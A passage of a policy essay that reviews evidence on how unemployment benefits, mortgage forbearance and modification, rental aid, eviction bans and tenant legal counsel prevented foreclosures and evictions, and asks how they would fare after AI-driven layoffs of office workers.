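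Kessler's result doesn't show that benefits did nothing, because the margin of error also grew. If the total number of foreclosure starts prevented fell by the same 42 percent, it would be about 750,000 instead of 1.3 million. The most reasonable estimate seems to be in the hundreds of thousands, though the data can't rule out a much smaller number. Melzer also cautions, in the American Economic Association's *Home security* (2018), that benefit extensions would be unlikely to have such a large effect in a milder downturn.

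The federal government spent $250 billion on the extensions between 2008 and 2012. If the estimate of 1.4 million foreclosures avoided is right, that comes to about $180,000 for each one, which is expensive as a way of saving homes alone. But most of the money went to people who were renting or would have kept their homes anyway, and they used it for food and other bills.

### Raised benefits in the pandemic

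In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit. It also lengthened payments by up to 13 weeks and opened the system to contractors, gig workers and people with short work histories. In California the example renter would have received $992 a week, 26 percent more than their old wage. Stimulus payments and rising house prices also helped owners who lost income (Brookings 2022), so benefits were not the only reason for the low number of foreclosures in those years.

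The $600 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits ended at the end of July 2020. A $300 supplement replaced it for six weeks, after which recipients had only state benefits, averaging around $350 a week. Berkowitz and Basu's *Unmet Social Needs And Worse Mental Health* measured the effect of this cut using Census Bureau survey data on 122,133 working-age adults whose households had lost income and not recovered it. The paper compared those living partly on unemployment benefits with those who weren't, before and after the supplement ended. The share of recipients who had missed the previous month's housing payment rose by 10.8 percentage points relative to the others.

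That is a large effect for a few months, but only about 3 percent of the people invited to the survey responded. Recipients in the autumn had probably been out of work longer than those in June, so some of the rise may reflect savings that were running out anyway. By December 2020, 19 percent of renters and 11 percent of owners with mortgages were behind on their housing payments, according to *Bolstering the housing safety net* (Collinson, Ellen and Keys, 2021).

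A second test came in 2021, when 26 states withdrew from the federal programmes before they expired that September. Flamang and Kancherla argue that politics drove the decision more than local economic conditions, since Republicans governed 21 of the 22 states that left in June. They measured how strongly a county's unemployment rate predicted its missed loan payments. Before the pandemic, each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with a car loan delinquency rate about 0.4 points higher. While benefits were raised, the link was roughly half as strong. About four months after a state withdrew, the link had strengthened again by 0.2 points.

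This test couldn't include mortgages, because forbearance kept missed payments out of credit records, or rent, which doesn't usually appear in those records. The evidence for housing is therefore indirect. *Historic Unemployment Programs Provided Vital Support to Workers and the Economy*, from the Washington research institute CBPP, cites government researchers who found that benefits also helped people keep up with rent and mortgage payments.

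### The two households with benefits

The example owner's take-home pay of $9,000 a month implies a salary of about $150,000. Before tax, the benefits available now would change the two households' cover like this:

| | No benefits | Florida | California | Washington State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks paid | 0 | 12 | 26 | 26 |
| Owner's weekly benefit | $0 | $275 | $450 | $1,208 |
| Owner's cover | 4.6 months | 5.1 months | 6.4 months | 9.4 months |
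| Renter's weekly benefit | $0 | $275 | $392 | $393 |
| Renter's cover | 10 days | 18 days | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |

In California, savings and benefits total $41,700, just enough to cover the owner's $39,000 of essentials during the short shock. In Florida, the owner would still fall nearly $6,000 behind, compared with $9,000 without benefits.

The renter's cover barely changes, but the debt builds up much more slowly. With half their old pay coming in, the Californian renter is short by $1,000 a month instead of $2,700. They fall three months behind on rent, the point at which many landlords sue, in the fifth month instead of the third. If the court process then takes a month, the renter may barely manage to stay in the home until the new job starts, owing about $5,100 in back rent. The new pay doesn't cover the essentials, so the renter would need help to pay off that debt.

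Neither household gets through the long shock. The owner's essentials cost $78,000 for a year, which leaves the owner about $36,000 short in California and $17,000 short in Washington.

### What benefits would miss in an AI shock

Extra weeks of benefits would help, but states pay them only when unemployment is high. The permanent federal scheme, Extended Benefits, adds 13 weeks when the unemployment rate among insured workers passes 5 percent and is well above its recent level. Some states also use the ordinary unemployment rate, paying 13 extra weeks when it is above 6.5 percent and 20 when it is above 8 percent. In September 2026 no state met the conditions, according to CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* Only Massachusetts paid more than 26 weeks, with a maximum of 30 because unemployment in one of its metropolitan areas had passed 5.1 percent.

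A severe shock to office work could easily stay below these thresholds. If employers cut 5 percent of the 37.1 million most exposed jobs and all those workers were unemployed at once, national unemployment would rise from 4.0 to about 5.1 percent. Unemployment in Washington, D.C., was still below 6.5 percent in August 2025, after the federal job cuts. No trigger depends on occupation, so a programmer in a state with low unemployment gets no extra weeks of benefits even if hardly anyone is hiring programmers.

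Congress could pass a special extension of benefits, as it did in June 2008. Another 26 weeks would take the owner through the whole year in Washington State, but only to 8.2 months in California. For well-paid workers in most states, the low cap on benefits is at least as big a problem as the time limit.

Benefits also do little for someone who keeps working for less pay. California ignores a quarter of a claimant's weekly wages (or $25, if that is more) and deducts the rest from the weekly benefit. Even the maximum benefit disappears once a new job pays $600 a week, or $31,200 a year. The 2028 memo's product manager, now making $45,000 as a driver, would get no benefit, and neither would a waiter who lost a tenth of their shifts.

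Wage insurance fits this case. It pays people who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages for a limited time. The United States ran a small version for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign competition. It covered half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, for people earning no more than $50,000 in the new job. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit and found that those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project, offered randomly chosen displaced workers three quarters of their lost pay for up to two years and had only a small effect on employment. Neither study measured missed housing payments.

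Under the American rules, the example renter, if old enough, would get about $417 a month after the long shock, against a shortfall of $670. The owner would earn too much to qualify. A more generous version that paid half the lost salary, with no limit, would give the owner about $1,875 a month before tax, far more than the $200 monthly shortfall. But payments would start only with the new job, when the owner in California would already be $36,000 behind. Clearing that debt would take nearly two years, and the lender would have to be willing to wait.

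## What forbearance and mortgage relief prevented

Mortgage relief lowers a household's monthly bills, while unemployment benefits add income. The example owner spends $6,500 a month on essentials, including a $2,950 mortgage payment. Pausing that payment frees up more money than California's maximum unemployment benefit of about $1,950 a month would provide, but the owner still owes the paused payments afterwards.

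### From a pause to a changed loan

A company called a servicer collects mortgage payments and deals with borrowers who fall behind. It often doesn't own the loan, and it has to follow rules that the loan's owner or insurer writes. For most American mortgages, the rules come from the FHA, the VA, or Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy loans from lenders. Moulton, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Vulnerable Homeowners in a Time of Crisis*, describe the steps that borrowers now go through:

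| Step | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans | FHA loans |
|---|---|---|
| Forbearance | Up to 6 months at first, 12 in total | Up to 3 months at first, 12 in total |
| Repaying the missed amount | At once, or typically over 12 months | At once, or over up to 24 months |
| Moving the missed amount to the end of the loan | Payment deferral, with no interest | Partial claim, an interest-free second loan |
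| Lowering the payment | Modification at the old interest rate or the current one, whichever is lower | Modification at the current rate, or a three-year payment supplement |
| Giving up the home | Sale, short sale or foreclosure | Sale, short sale or foreclosure |

A borrower starts forbearance by telling the servicer about a hardship. When the pause in payments ends, the servicer judges what the borrower can afford. Borrowers with money to spare repay the missed amount. Those who can afford only their old payment get a deferral or partial claim, and those who can't afford even that may get a loan modification.

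A loan modification could raise the monthly payment for an owner with a 3 percent FHA loan, even with longer to repay, because it would replace that rate with today's higher one. The servicer can then offer a payment supplement, which covers part of the payment for three years and adds the cost to the interest-free second loan.

### Slow help after 2008

Almost none of this relief existed when the 2008 crisis began. Borrowers had to negotiate with their servicers one at a time, as Collinson and colleagues describe, and many servicers offered little. A borrower in short-term trouble might get a few months' pause, but then had to repay the missed payments quickly. The servicer had to decide early whether the trouble was temporary or permanent, often without enough information to tell.

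The government's main response to the foreclosure wave was the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP), which began in 2009 and used subsidies to encourage mortgage modifications. A HAMP modification cut the borrower's payment to 31 percent of income for at least five years. The government hoped to help 3 to 4 million owners, but only 1.7 million got a modification. Servicers could choose whether to take part, many lacked the capacity, and applicants had to send in a lot of paperwork. By the time the government relaxed the rules in 2012, the worst of the wave had passed.

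Some of the paperwork was meant to screen out borrowers who could have kept paying without help, but it seems to have excluded many who needed it. When Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac asked for fewer documents for their own loan modifications in 2012 and 2013, many more borrowers accepted them, and the modifications failed only slightly more often.

### Lower payments or smaller debts

Many economists thought HAMP should also have forgiven debt, since lowering payments alone leaves underwater owners owing more than their homes are worth. Ganong and Noel tested the effects of lower payments and debt forgiveness separately in *Liquidity vs. Wealth in Household Debt Obligations* (2018), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2020.

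HAMP offered two types of modification. Both cut the monthly payment by the same amount for five years, but one forgave an average of $67,000 more debt. Servicers used a Treasury formula to estimate which type would be better for the loan's owner. Borrowers were 41 percentage points more likely to get the forgiveness if the formula slightly favored it than if it slightly favored the other type. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so any difference in their later defaults should come from the forgiveness.

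One group of borrowers had about $30,000 more mortgage debt forgiven than the other, but this changed their default rate by less than one percentage point over roughly the next three years. The margin of error rules out a fall of more than five points. Even on the most favourable reading of the data, the government spent $556,000 for each foreclosure it prevented this way.

A second comparison used borrowers close to HAMP's entry threshold. Those who paid slightly more than 31 percent of their income could join, but the programme barely lowered their payments because they were already near the target. Those just under the threshold couldn't join and instead got other modifications, which cut their payments by 18 percentage points more. Lenders paid for these cuts mainly by giving borrowers more years to repay, so the total value of the debt hardly changed. The deeper cuts reduced the default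 rate from 32 percent to about 26 percent, so each 1 percent off the payment cut defaults by about 1 percent. The JPMorganChase Institute found a larger effect, with a 10 percent payment cut reducing defaults by 22 percent.

These results fit Ganong and Noel's later work on why owners default. A borrower who is $100,000 underwater and has $30,000 forgiven owes the same payment next month, and still can't sell the house or borrow against it. Forgiveness might have worked if it had given owners enough equity to sell, but that would have cost about $100,000 for the average underwater borrower in the programme.

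### Paying the mortgage for unemployed owners

Setting a mortgage payment at 31 percent of income does not help an owner who has no income. Starting in 2010, the Treasury's $9.6 billion Hardest Hit Fund covered mortgage payments for unemployed owners in 18 states until they found work, for up to 15 or 18 months. Unlike forbearance, this left owners with no missed payments to make up.

Moulton, Chun and colleagues (2022), in *Does Temporary Mortgage Assistance for Unemployed Homeowners Reduce Longer-Term Mortgage Default?*, studied metropolitan areas that straddle a state line, where only owners on one side could apply for the assistance. The payments cut the chance of default over the next four years by about 40 percent, or 26 percentage points, which implies that roughly 63 percent of similar owners defaulted without the money and 37 percent with it.

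Aid also came slowly, with a median wait of six months after applying. Without unemployment benefits, the example owner would have run out of savings by then. When Ohio simplified its process, the share of applicants who got help rose by 22.7 percent, and foreclosures among all applicants fell by 7.5 percent.

Pennsylvania has run a permanent scheme, the Homeowners' Emergency Mortgage Assistance Program, since 1983, when its steel towns were losing jobs. It lends owners money to catch up on a mortgage, and in some cases to keep paying it, for up to two years, or three when unemployment is high. Applicants must show they will probably be able to resume payments within that time. Because the scheme is permanent, the state doesn't have to design a new one in the middle of a recession, but a worker whose old salary is gone for good might not qualify.

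### The pandemic pause

In March 2020 Congress gave homeowners with federally backed mortgages, about two thirds of the market, the right to pause payments. They only had to state that the pandemic had caused them hardship. The pause could last up to a year at first, and later up to 18 months. Lenders couldn't charge extra interest or report these borrowers as late. Many private lenders offered similar terms.

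Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tracked the credit records of more than 20 million people in *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19*. More than 90 percent of borrowers who could have paused a mortgage under the law chose not to. Across all types of debt, people with above-median incomes received 55 percent of the relief by value. That the relief reached higher earners is encouraging for office workers, many of whom earned too much for the stimulus cheques.

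Given how many people lost their jobs, Cherry and colleagues predicted that mortgage defaults would peak at 6.8 percent. The observed rate averaged less than 2 percent, a gap of 1.5 to 2.5 million defaults. Part of that gap exists because lenders reported borrowers who had stopped paying under forbearance as current.

Cherry and colleagues also compared mortgages just below the size limit for federal backing with those just above it. Below the limit, forbearance was 1.6 percentage points more common, and defaults fell short of predictions by an additional 0.7 points. By this measure, about two additional forbearances were associated with one fewer default.

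In practice, access to forbearance depended on the servicer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *Intermediation Frictions in Debt Relief* that a quarter of the FHA and VA borrowers who fell behind never got it. For similar loans, the share who missed out ranged from 10 percent at some servicers to 60 percent at others. Borrowers were most likely to miss out at small servicers and nonbanks, especially those with little cash. Servicers must keep paying investors when borrowers stop paying, so each forbearance reduces their cash.

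Kim and colleagues then compared borrowers whose servicers granted forbearance readily with those whose servicers didn't. At the more generous servicers, the share of borrowers behind on payments rose by up to 5 percentage points more, while the share who were late without protection was up to 0.4 points lower. So for each borrower protected by easier access, about a dozen others stopped paying who would otherwise have kept paying. Most of them seem to have been building up savings in case they lost their income, which was sensible in 2020. But the comparison suggests that the number of pauses is a poor guide to the number of homes saved, and that the two-to-one ratio is too generous for this group.

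Relatively few of the people who used forbearance lost their homes to foreclosure. Of the 8.8 million borrowers who had entered forbearance, 47 percent were paying normally in February 2024, and 38 percent had paid off the loan by refinancing or selling. Another 8 percent were late or negotiating with their servicer, 4 percent were in forbearance, and 1 percent were in foreclosure or had lost the home to it.

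### What else was helping

Income support and lower interest rates, along with forbearance, helped keep people in their homes during the pandemic. *Lessons Learned from Mortgage Borrower Policies and Outcomes during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Gerardi, Lambie-Hanson and Willen, 2022) measured mortgage payments as a share of the nation's disposable income. They estimate that lost income alone would have raised this share by about 0.2 percentage points. Forbearance lowered it by about the same amount in the first months, and lower interest rates had a similar effect later. Income support, including the extra unemployment benefits, lowered the share by more than forbearance and lower interest rates combined in all but one quarter.

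Rising house prices also helped, because owners who couldn't resume payments could sell. Goodman and Zhu, whose work Moulton and Drost's report summarises, tried to separate the effect of forbearance from the effect of prices. They compared Fannie Mae loans that became at least 90 days late in 2020 with similar loans from 2016. The 2020 loans did better even without forbearance, which reflects higher prices and government payments. Among the 2020 loans, those in forbearance were 46 percent less likely to go into foreclosure than those that weren't. That figure probably overstates the effect of forbearance a little, because borrowers who asked for a pause may have been better organised.

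Forbearance worked during the pandemic partly because many people got their jobs back quickly. New missed payments were concentrated in the first two or three months, and most borrowers needed only a few months of help. A wave of refinancing also gave mortgage servicers an unusual supply of cash. Gerardi and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether forbearance would be as effective in another crisis. If AI permanently replaced office workers, rehiring would be the least likely of these conditions to recur, and a city with many layoffs couldn't count on rising house prices either.

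The Homeowner Assistance Fund, a $10 billion federal programme that began in 2021, had given $7.8 billion to more than 570,000 owners by March 2025, or about $13,700 each. In Ohio, recipients had lost more income, for longer, than owners who used only forbearance. More than 80 percent of the Ohio recipients were paying on time at the end of 2023, although many had previously been in default. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have recovered without the grants.

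### Many late loans, few lost homes in Ireland

When incomes stay low and lenders rarely repossess, many borrowers can fall far behind on their mortgages and still keep their homes, as happened in Ireland after 2008. Unemployment there rose to about 15 percent and house prices fell by about half. By late 2013, roughly 99,000 mortgages on people's main homes, around one in eight, were more than 90 days late, but lenders took back only hundreds of those homes that year. The central bank made lenders negotiate before going to court, and a 2011 court ruling blocked many cases until parliament changed the law in 2013.

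Irish lenders eventually changed the terms of more than 100,000 of these mortgages, but tens of thousands of other borrowers fell more than two years behind. They still had their homes, but many had little prospect of repaying their debts. New borrowers probably paid for some of this, since Irish mortgage rates stayed among the highest in the euro area for years. The number of people who lost their homes in an AI shock would therefore depend on how fast governments let lenders act, as well as on the number of defaults. California and Texas allow much faster foreclosures than Ireland did.

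### Tighter rules since 2025

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made the pandemic steps permanent in October 2023. The FHA kept its emergency options until the end of September 2025, then replaced them with a stricter version. Borrowers can now get a deferral, modification or similar lasting help only once every 24 months, instead of every 18. Those who need a lower payment must first make trial payments. Anyone who fails the trial can't get another trial or any other lasting option for keeping the home, according to HUD's *Loss Mitigation Options Questions and Answers* (2025).

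HUD revised its mortgage relief options because too many borrowers were falling behind again after getting help, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD further revises servicing and claims requirements and loss mitigation options* (2025). More than a million FHA borrowers have received a partial claim since the pandemic began. In a statement quoted by Valuation Review, the FHA said the emergency rules had "set up many FHA borrowers for failure" and let others abuse the process.

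VA borrowers have fewer options. In May 2025 the VA closed a programme that had bought struggling veterans' loans and lowered their payments. Congress has since allowed the VA to offer more help, but in March 2026 the agency was still working out how, and legal limits will keep its options narrower than those of other loan programmes.

These changes may help explain why foreclosures rose while unemployment fell, as Marina Walsh suggests in the statement McBride quotes. The timing fits, because the FHA's new rules took effect almost exactly a year before the latest figures. Over that year, serious delinquency rose far more among FHA loans than among conventional ones, most of which kept the more generous steps. The VA's foreclosure rate is 1.06 percent, the highest since late 2016.

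FHA borrowers also have lower incomes and bought more recently, so they would be under more strain whatever the rules. If the FHA is right that repeated help was failing, some of these foreclosures would have happened eventually, and the new rules only brought them forward. The share of FHA loans that were seriously late was flat in the latest quarter, which would make sense if the rule change had released a backlog that has now mostly cleared, though one quarter is weak evidence. I think the tighter rules probably account for some of the rise, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

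The 24-month limit could be a particular problem in an AI shock. A clerk who gets a modification after one layoff, finds similar work and loses that job to the same software a year later would not qualify for lasting help again.

### An automatic pause

Collinson and colleagues propose automatically giving low- and middle-income owners three months of forbearance whenever local unemployment, averaged over three months, rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. Servicers would write to tell borrowers that no payment was due, and borrowers could opt out. In September 2020, about 400,000 borrowers were behind on their mortgages even though they qualified for forbearance, and an automatic system would have reached them.

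Local unemployment figures are erratic, so the trigger would sometimes go off when unemployment hadn't really risen. Collinson and colleagues suggest that a rise of 0.75 points might work better. Many people who still had jobs would also get the pause. Servicers would need cash to keep paying investors, so the proposal includes a joint public and private fund they could draw on.

The pause's trigger would suit an AI shock better than the trigger for extended unemployment benefits. If AI layoffs raised unemployment from 4.0 to 5.1 percent, much of the country would qualify for the pause, but almost no state would pay extra weeks of benefits. In Washington, D.C., unemployment rose by 0.7 points between January and August 2025, probably enough to trigger the half-point version. But the example owner, on $150,000, would earn too much to qualify in most places, because the proposal covers only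 households below their area's median income. Three months is also a short time to find work when a whole occupation is shrinking.

### The owner with a 12-month pause

A full pause leaves the owner with $3,550 of essentials to cover each month. If the pause lasts 12 months, cover changes like this:

| | No benefits | Florida | California | Washington State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover without a pause (months) | 4.6 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
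| Cover with a pause (months) | 8.5 | 9.4 | 11.7 | 14.9 |

In California the owner almost gets through the long shock's year without pay, but then has no savings and owes $35,400 in missed payments.

A payment pause works well for the short shock. After six months the Californian owner owes $17,700 in missed payments and still has $20,400 saved, enough to repay them all at once. Without benefits the owner would have only $8,700 left, but could ask to move the missed payments to the end of the loan. The new job covers the old mortgage payment again.

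After the long shock, the owner who put 10 percent down on a $450,000 home at 6.5 percent interest would be $200 a month short even if the servicer deferred all $35,400 in missed payments. Extending the loan to 40 years would cut the payment by about $190, nearly closing the gap. But if the servicer instead added the missed payments to the balance and charged interest on them, the payment would stay at about $2,950 even with the longer term. Whether this owner keeps the home could therefore depend on whether the servicer defers the missed payments or adds them to the balance.

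The owner could also sell, but a long pause makes that harder. Twelve missed payments would add about $31,000 to this owner's debt, so a sale at the original price would leave a $13,000 shortfall instead of an $18,000 surplus. With selling costs of 6 percent, an owner needs about 13 percent equity at the start to pause for a year and then sell without adding cash. If prices fell 11 percent during that year, the owner would need about 23 percent.

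A pause therefore suits owners with a budget like this one if they expect to earn at least 72 percent of their old pay again. Those who will earn slightly less need a lower payment as well as a pause. With a 75 percent pay cut, like the product manager's in the 2028 memo, the example owner would take home $2,250 a month, which is less than food and other essentials cost. The owner couldn't stay even with no mortgage payment, and would do better to sell in the first few months than to wait for the pause to end.

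## What rental aid, eviction bans and legal help prevented

A homeowner in trouble can ask a mortgage servicer for a pause in payments, but a renter can only ask the landlord. In 2020 governments gave renters something like forbearance by stopping landlords from suing over unpaid rent. Renters still owed the missed payments, which would come to $14,400 for the example renter after a year without paying.

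### Eviction bans

The first federal eviction ban ran from March 27 to July 24, 2020. It covered buildings with federal subsidies or federally backed loans, which held somewhere between 28 and 46 percent of rented homes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued a broader ban that September, which tenants had to sign a declaration of hardship to use. The Supreme Court struck it down in August 2021. Forty-three states also had bans in the early weeks of the pandemic, but most let them lapse by late summer 2020.

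Hepburn, Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting the Most Vulnerable*, counted eviction filings in 31 cities from mid-March 2020 to the end of 2021 and found 57.6 percent fewer than normal. The bans that worked best blocked evictions early, by stopping landlords from giving notice, filing or getting a hearing. In Harris County, which includes Houston, courts kept accepting new cases under the CDC ban, and landlords filed more than 500 a week, about 60 percent of the usual number. Hepburn and colleagues could not separate the effect of the bans from that of the benefits, stimulus cheques and rental aid that arrived in the same months.

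A 57.6 percent fall in filings over 21 and a half months amounts to about a year's worth of ordinary filings. If landlords had only postponed those cases, filings should have been far above normal in later years, but the Eviction Lab's total for 2024 was close to normal, and the 2023 total was only a little higher. Many tenants had presumably found work, received aid or moved out before their landlords could sue.

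But the protection ended with the bans, and eviction filings in some cities have since risen well above their old levels. KPRC 2 (2025), a Houston television station, reported 6,536 filings in the city in February 2025, compared with 4,284 in a normal February.

### Emergency rental aid in four cities

Congress also set aside $46.6 billion to pay off overdue rent, and 3.8 million households had received some of it by the end of 2021. The best evidence on what such grants achieve comes from smaller local programmes that started in 2020. They had so many applicants that they used lotteries to decide who was offered a grant, so later differences between winners and losers should come from the money. *The Effects of Emergency Rental Assistance During the Pandemic* (Collinson, DeFusco and colleagues, 2024) examines five of these programmes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and Seattle and their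 surrounding counties. The five programmes gave out about $200 million in grants of $1,000 to $3,400.

| Outcome | Without aid (%) | Effect of aid (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid last month's rent in full (survey) | about 55 | +8.2 |
| Worried about eviction (survey) | about 29 | −4.7 |
| Moved within ten months | 9.3 | −0.8, indistinguishable from zero |
| Sued within two months of the ban ending, Chicago city programme | 0.5 | −0.3, weak evidence |
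| Used homeless services within nine months, Chicago nonprofit programme | 0.55 | −0.35 |

The money went toward rent, according to surveys that only 13 to 40 percent of applicants answered. The aid had little effect on whether people kept their homes. In King County, which includes Seattle, it appeared to raise the use of homeless services by 2 percentage points, perhaps because staff referred rejected applicants to those services.

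The effects were small partly because very few applicants were about to lose their homes. Eviction bans were in force, and other benefits were unusually generous. Landlords also had little to gain from evicting tenants while rents were falling and vacancies rising. More than 70 percent of the applicants who had missed rent said they had some agreement with their landlord. Much of the money therefore paid debts that landlords would have tolerated for a while anyway.

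The Chicago nonprofit programme was an exception, but it is consistent with this explanation. It sought out people who couldn't get federal help, such as undocumented immigrants, and its grants cut the use of homeless services by about two thirds.

Between 10 and 13 million households were behind on rent while these lotteries ran. By spring 2021 the number had fallen to about 7 million. The large federal aid programme had only just begun paying landlords, so jobs, benefits and stimulus payments must have caused most of the drop. The federal grants were typically larger than the lottery grants and came later, so they may have worked differently. *Emergency Rental Assistance Reduced Eviction Filings in Vulnerable Neighborhoods During the Pandemic* (Bourret, 2026) describes a Berkeley working paper that found the federal grants did reduce filings in vulnerable neighbourhoods. Comparing neighbourhoods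 is a weaker test than a lottery, because places that got more aid may have differed in other ways.

### Small payments outside a crisis

In ordinary times, payments of about the same size seem to have prevented a lot of homelessness. Evans, Sullivan and Wallskog (2016), in *The Impact of Homelessness Prevention Programs on Homelessness*, studied 4,448 people who phoned a Chicago call centre for help with rent or a deposit between 2010 and 2012. Whether the centre had money varied from day to day, so people who called when it did were much like those who called when it didn't. Those who called when money was available were 76 percent less likely to enter a shelter within six months.

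*Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness* (Phillips and Sullivan, 2023) reports a randomised trial in Santa Clara County, California, where rents are very high. Staff gave each applicant a risk score from 0 to 29. They helped everyone who scored above 13 and nobody who scored below 8, and a computer chose at random among the rest. The 1,263 people in the draw could not show that they would be able to pay future rent, which disqualified them from most other programmes. An offer of help was worth about $1,900 on average, roughly one month's rent.

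| Group | Became homeless without aid (%) | Fall with aid (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago callers, 2010–2012 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Santa Clara, enrolled before March 2020 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Santa Clara, enrolled in the pandemic | 1.2 | none detectable |

These figures cover the first six months and count only people who used shelters or, in Santa Clara, other services for homeless people.

Homelessness is rare even among people who ask for help to avoid it. In Santa Clara, 96 of every 100 applicants would have stayed out of the homeless system for six months without a payment. Helping 100 people cost about $214,000, including staff time, and prevented roughly four cases of homelessness, or about $56,000 per case. The Chicago estimate of $10,300 per case is much lower, but it is hard to reconcile with an average payment of about $750 and 1.6 cases prevented per 100 callers, which would give about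 $47,000 per case.

Phillips and Sullivan estimate that each dollar of net cost produced $2.47 of benefits. More than half of the benefits come from an expected fall in violent crime, which they took from an earlier study and did not measure themselves.

Applicants to the earlier prevention programmes faced a higher risk of homelessness than applicants during the pandemic, so the earlier programmes' success does not show that they were better at choosing whom to help. The two kinds of programme had similar applicants, and often the same agencies ran them. In Seattle's county, 19.7 percent of the pandemic applicants had moved in the year before March 2020, compared with 18.1 percent in an earlier prevention programme. In the Santa Clara trial, applicants who enrolled after the pandemic began were less than a third as likely to become homeless without aid as those who enrolled before it. Even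 if aid had prevented every case among the later applicants, it could have kept only about one in a hundred from becoming homeless.

An AI shock would probably look more like ordinary times than like 2020, with regular unemployment benefits that run out and no eviction ban. One-off payments might then help more than the pandemic lotteries suggest, especially where rents are high and landlords can easily find new tenants. Clerks and service workers would probably benefit more from these payments than managers. NLIHC's *Homelessness Prevention Programs Improve Outcomes and Save Money* (2016), the housing advocacy group's summary of the Chicago study, reports an 88 percent fall in shelter use among callers with below-median incomes and no detectable effect among the rest.

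The Santa Clara results suggest that aid may also help people whose pay stays low. Among applicants without proof of enough future income, aid had cut homelessness a year later by 5.1 percentage points from a base of 7.2 percent. Address records were too incomplete to show whether aid also helped them stay in their homes, and some who avoided a shelter may have moved in with relatives.

### A lawyer in eviction court

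A right to counsel gives tenants a free lawyer in eviction cases. Before New York City introduced one in 2017, about 1 percent of tenants in housing court had a lawyer, compared with at least 95 percent of landlords. The city phased the programme in by ZIP code, so researchers could compare areas that had it with areas that did not yet have it.

*The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* (Cassidy and Currie, 2022) used this rollout to study 727,703 cases (Princeton University, 2022) and found that tenants who gained lawyers faced fewer judgments and smaller debts. Cassidy and Currie later estimated that having a lawyer reduced eviction orders by 32 percentage points and lengthened cases by almost three months.

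Randomised trials of legal help elsewhere have been less encouraging, with several finding little or no effect on eviction orders. In San Diego, 5 percent of tenants with a lawyer kept their home, compared with 1 percent of those without. The New York programme may have been better run, or the tenants in the trials may have been different from those in New York.

Brodie and Bowman (2023), in *Lawyers Aren't Rent*, argue that lawyers can't do much because most tenants have no legal defence, and that "most tenants facing eviction need rent money, not lawyers". Humphries and colleagues similarly conclude that delays give everyone more time but prevent few evictions, because they found that few sued tenants would have resumed paying. Chicago Booth's *There's No Easy Way to Stem Evictions* reports that none of the policies they modelled would change eviction rates by as much as 10 percent. Paying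 landlords to wait prevented more evictions than slowing the courts.

### How protection could raise homelessness

Abramson (2026), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Policies*, argues that a right to counsel can make housing less secure. In the paper's model of the San Diego rental market, landlords set each tenant's rent high enough to cover the expected cost of missed payments. Stronger protection raises that cost, so rents rise most for the tenants who seem most likely to stop paying. Tenants who can't afford the cheapest home, at $795 a month, go without housing.

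The San Diego trial supplied the numbers. A lawyer lengthened the average eviction from 38 days to 50 and cut the share of the debt that tenants had to repay from 71.5 to 56.5 percent. On the cheapest home, the landlord's expected loss from a tenant who stops paying is:

- without a lawyer, $795 × 38/30 × (1 − 0.715) = $287
- with a lawyer, $795 × 50/30 × (1 − 0.565) = $576

The landlord must charge about $50 more a month to recover the extra $289 from a tenant likely to stop paying after six months, or about $100 more a month if the tenant is likely to stop after three.

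In the model, homelessness rises by about 13 percent. The share of defaults that end in eviction falls only from 96 to 92 percent, because only 2 percent of defaults start with a purely temporary loss of income. The other tenants can't catch up however long they have. Eviction filings fall a little, mainly because the riskiest tenants no longer have leases.

Rental assistance has the opposite effect. Abramson tested a subsidy of $400 a month for renters in the cheapest homes with less than $900 in combined income and savings. Fewer recipients missed rent, so landlords needed less protection against losses. Homelessness fell from 3.35 to 2.18 percent of the population, and eviction filings fell by two thirds. The subsidy cost $63.6 million a year, slightly less than it saved on homeless services.

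A temporary eviction ban also worked in the model, after a jump in unemployment like the one in spring 2020. Many who lost jobs then were skilled workers who soon found new ones, so they could repay their rent before the ban ended. Landlords knew the ban was temporary and raised rents only slightly. After an AI shock, skilled workers might not find new jobs so quickly, because the kind of work they did could be gone.

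The model has weak points, some of which Abramson acknowledges. It assumes that nobody moves between cities, so a generous subsidy can't attract poor renters from elsewhere. It also assumes that income doesn't respond to policy, so aid can't discourage work. Landlords in the model sue every tenant who misses rent, while real landlords often wait, so the model may understate what either policy could do. Its homelessness rate includes people doubling up with others, so a 13 percent rise would not mean 13 percent more people in shelters.

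Evidence from New York supports part of the argument. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, compared homes near the borders between ZIP codes that got the programme at different times. Within two years, advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month, or 0.9 to 1.6 percent, and by more where evictions had been common. The model predicts a similar rise for San Diego's cheapest homes, from $800 to $814. After weighing higher rents against better results in court, Collinson and colleagues estimate a net loss to tenants of about $12 a month per household. They found broadly similar effects on rents in Connecticut.

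Landry, in *The Effect of Access to Council on Evictions*, found that the same New York programme reduced evictions by 23 points with no significant rise in rents. A rent rise of about 1 percent is easy to miss, so this contradicts the model only mildly. A more serious problem is that New York landlords seem not to have become choosier, since the harm in the model comes mostly from shutting out risky tenants. The credit scores of tenants moving into the covered areas did not change. Strong protection probably raises rents a little, but it is much less certain whether it raises homelessness, and no city has yet provided a direct test.

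### What is left in 2026

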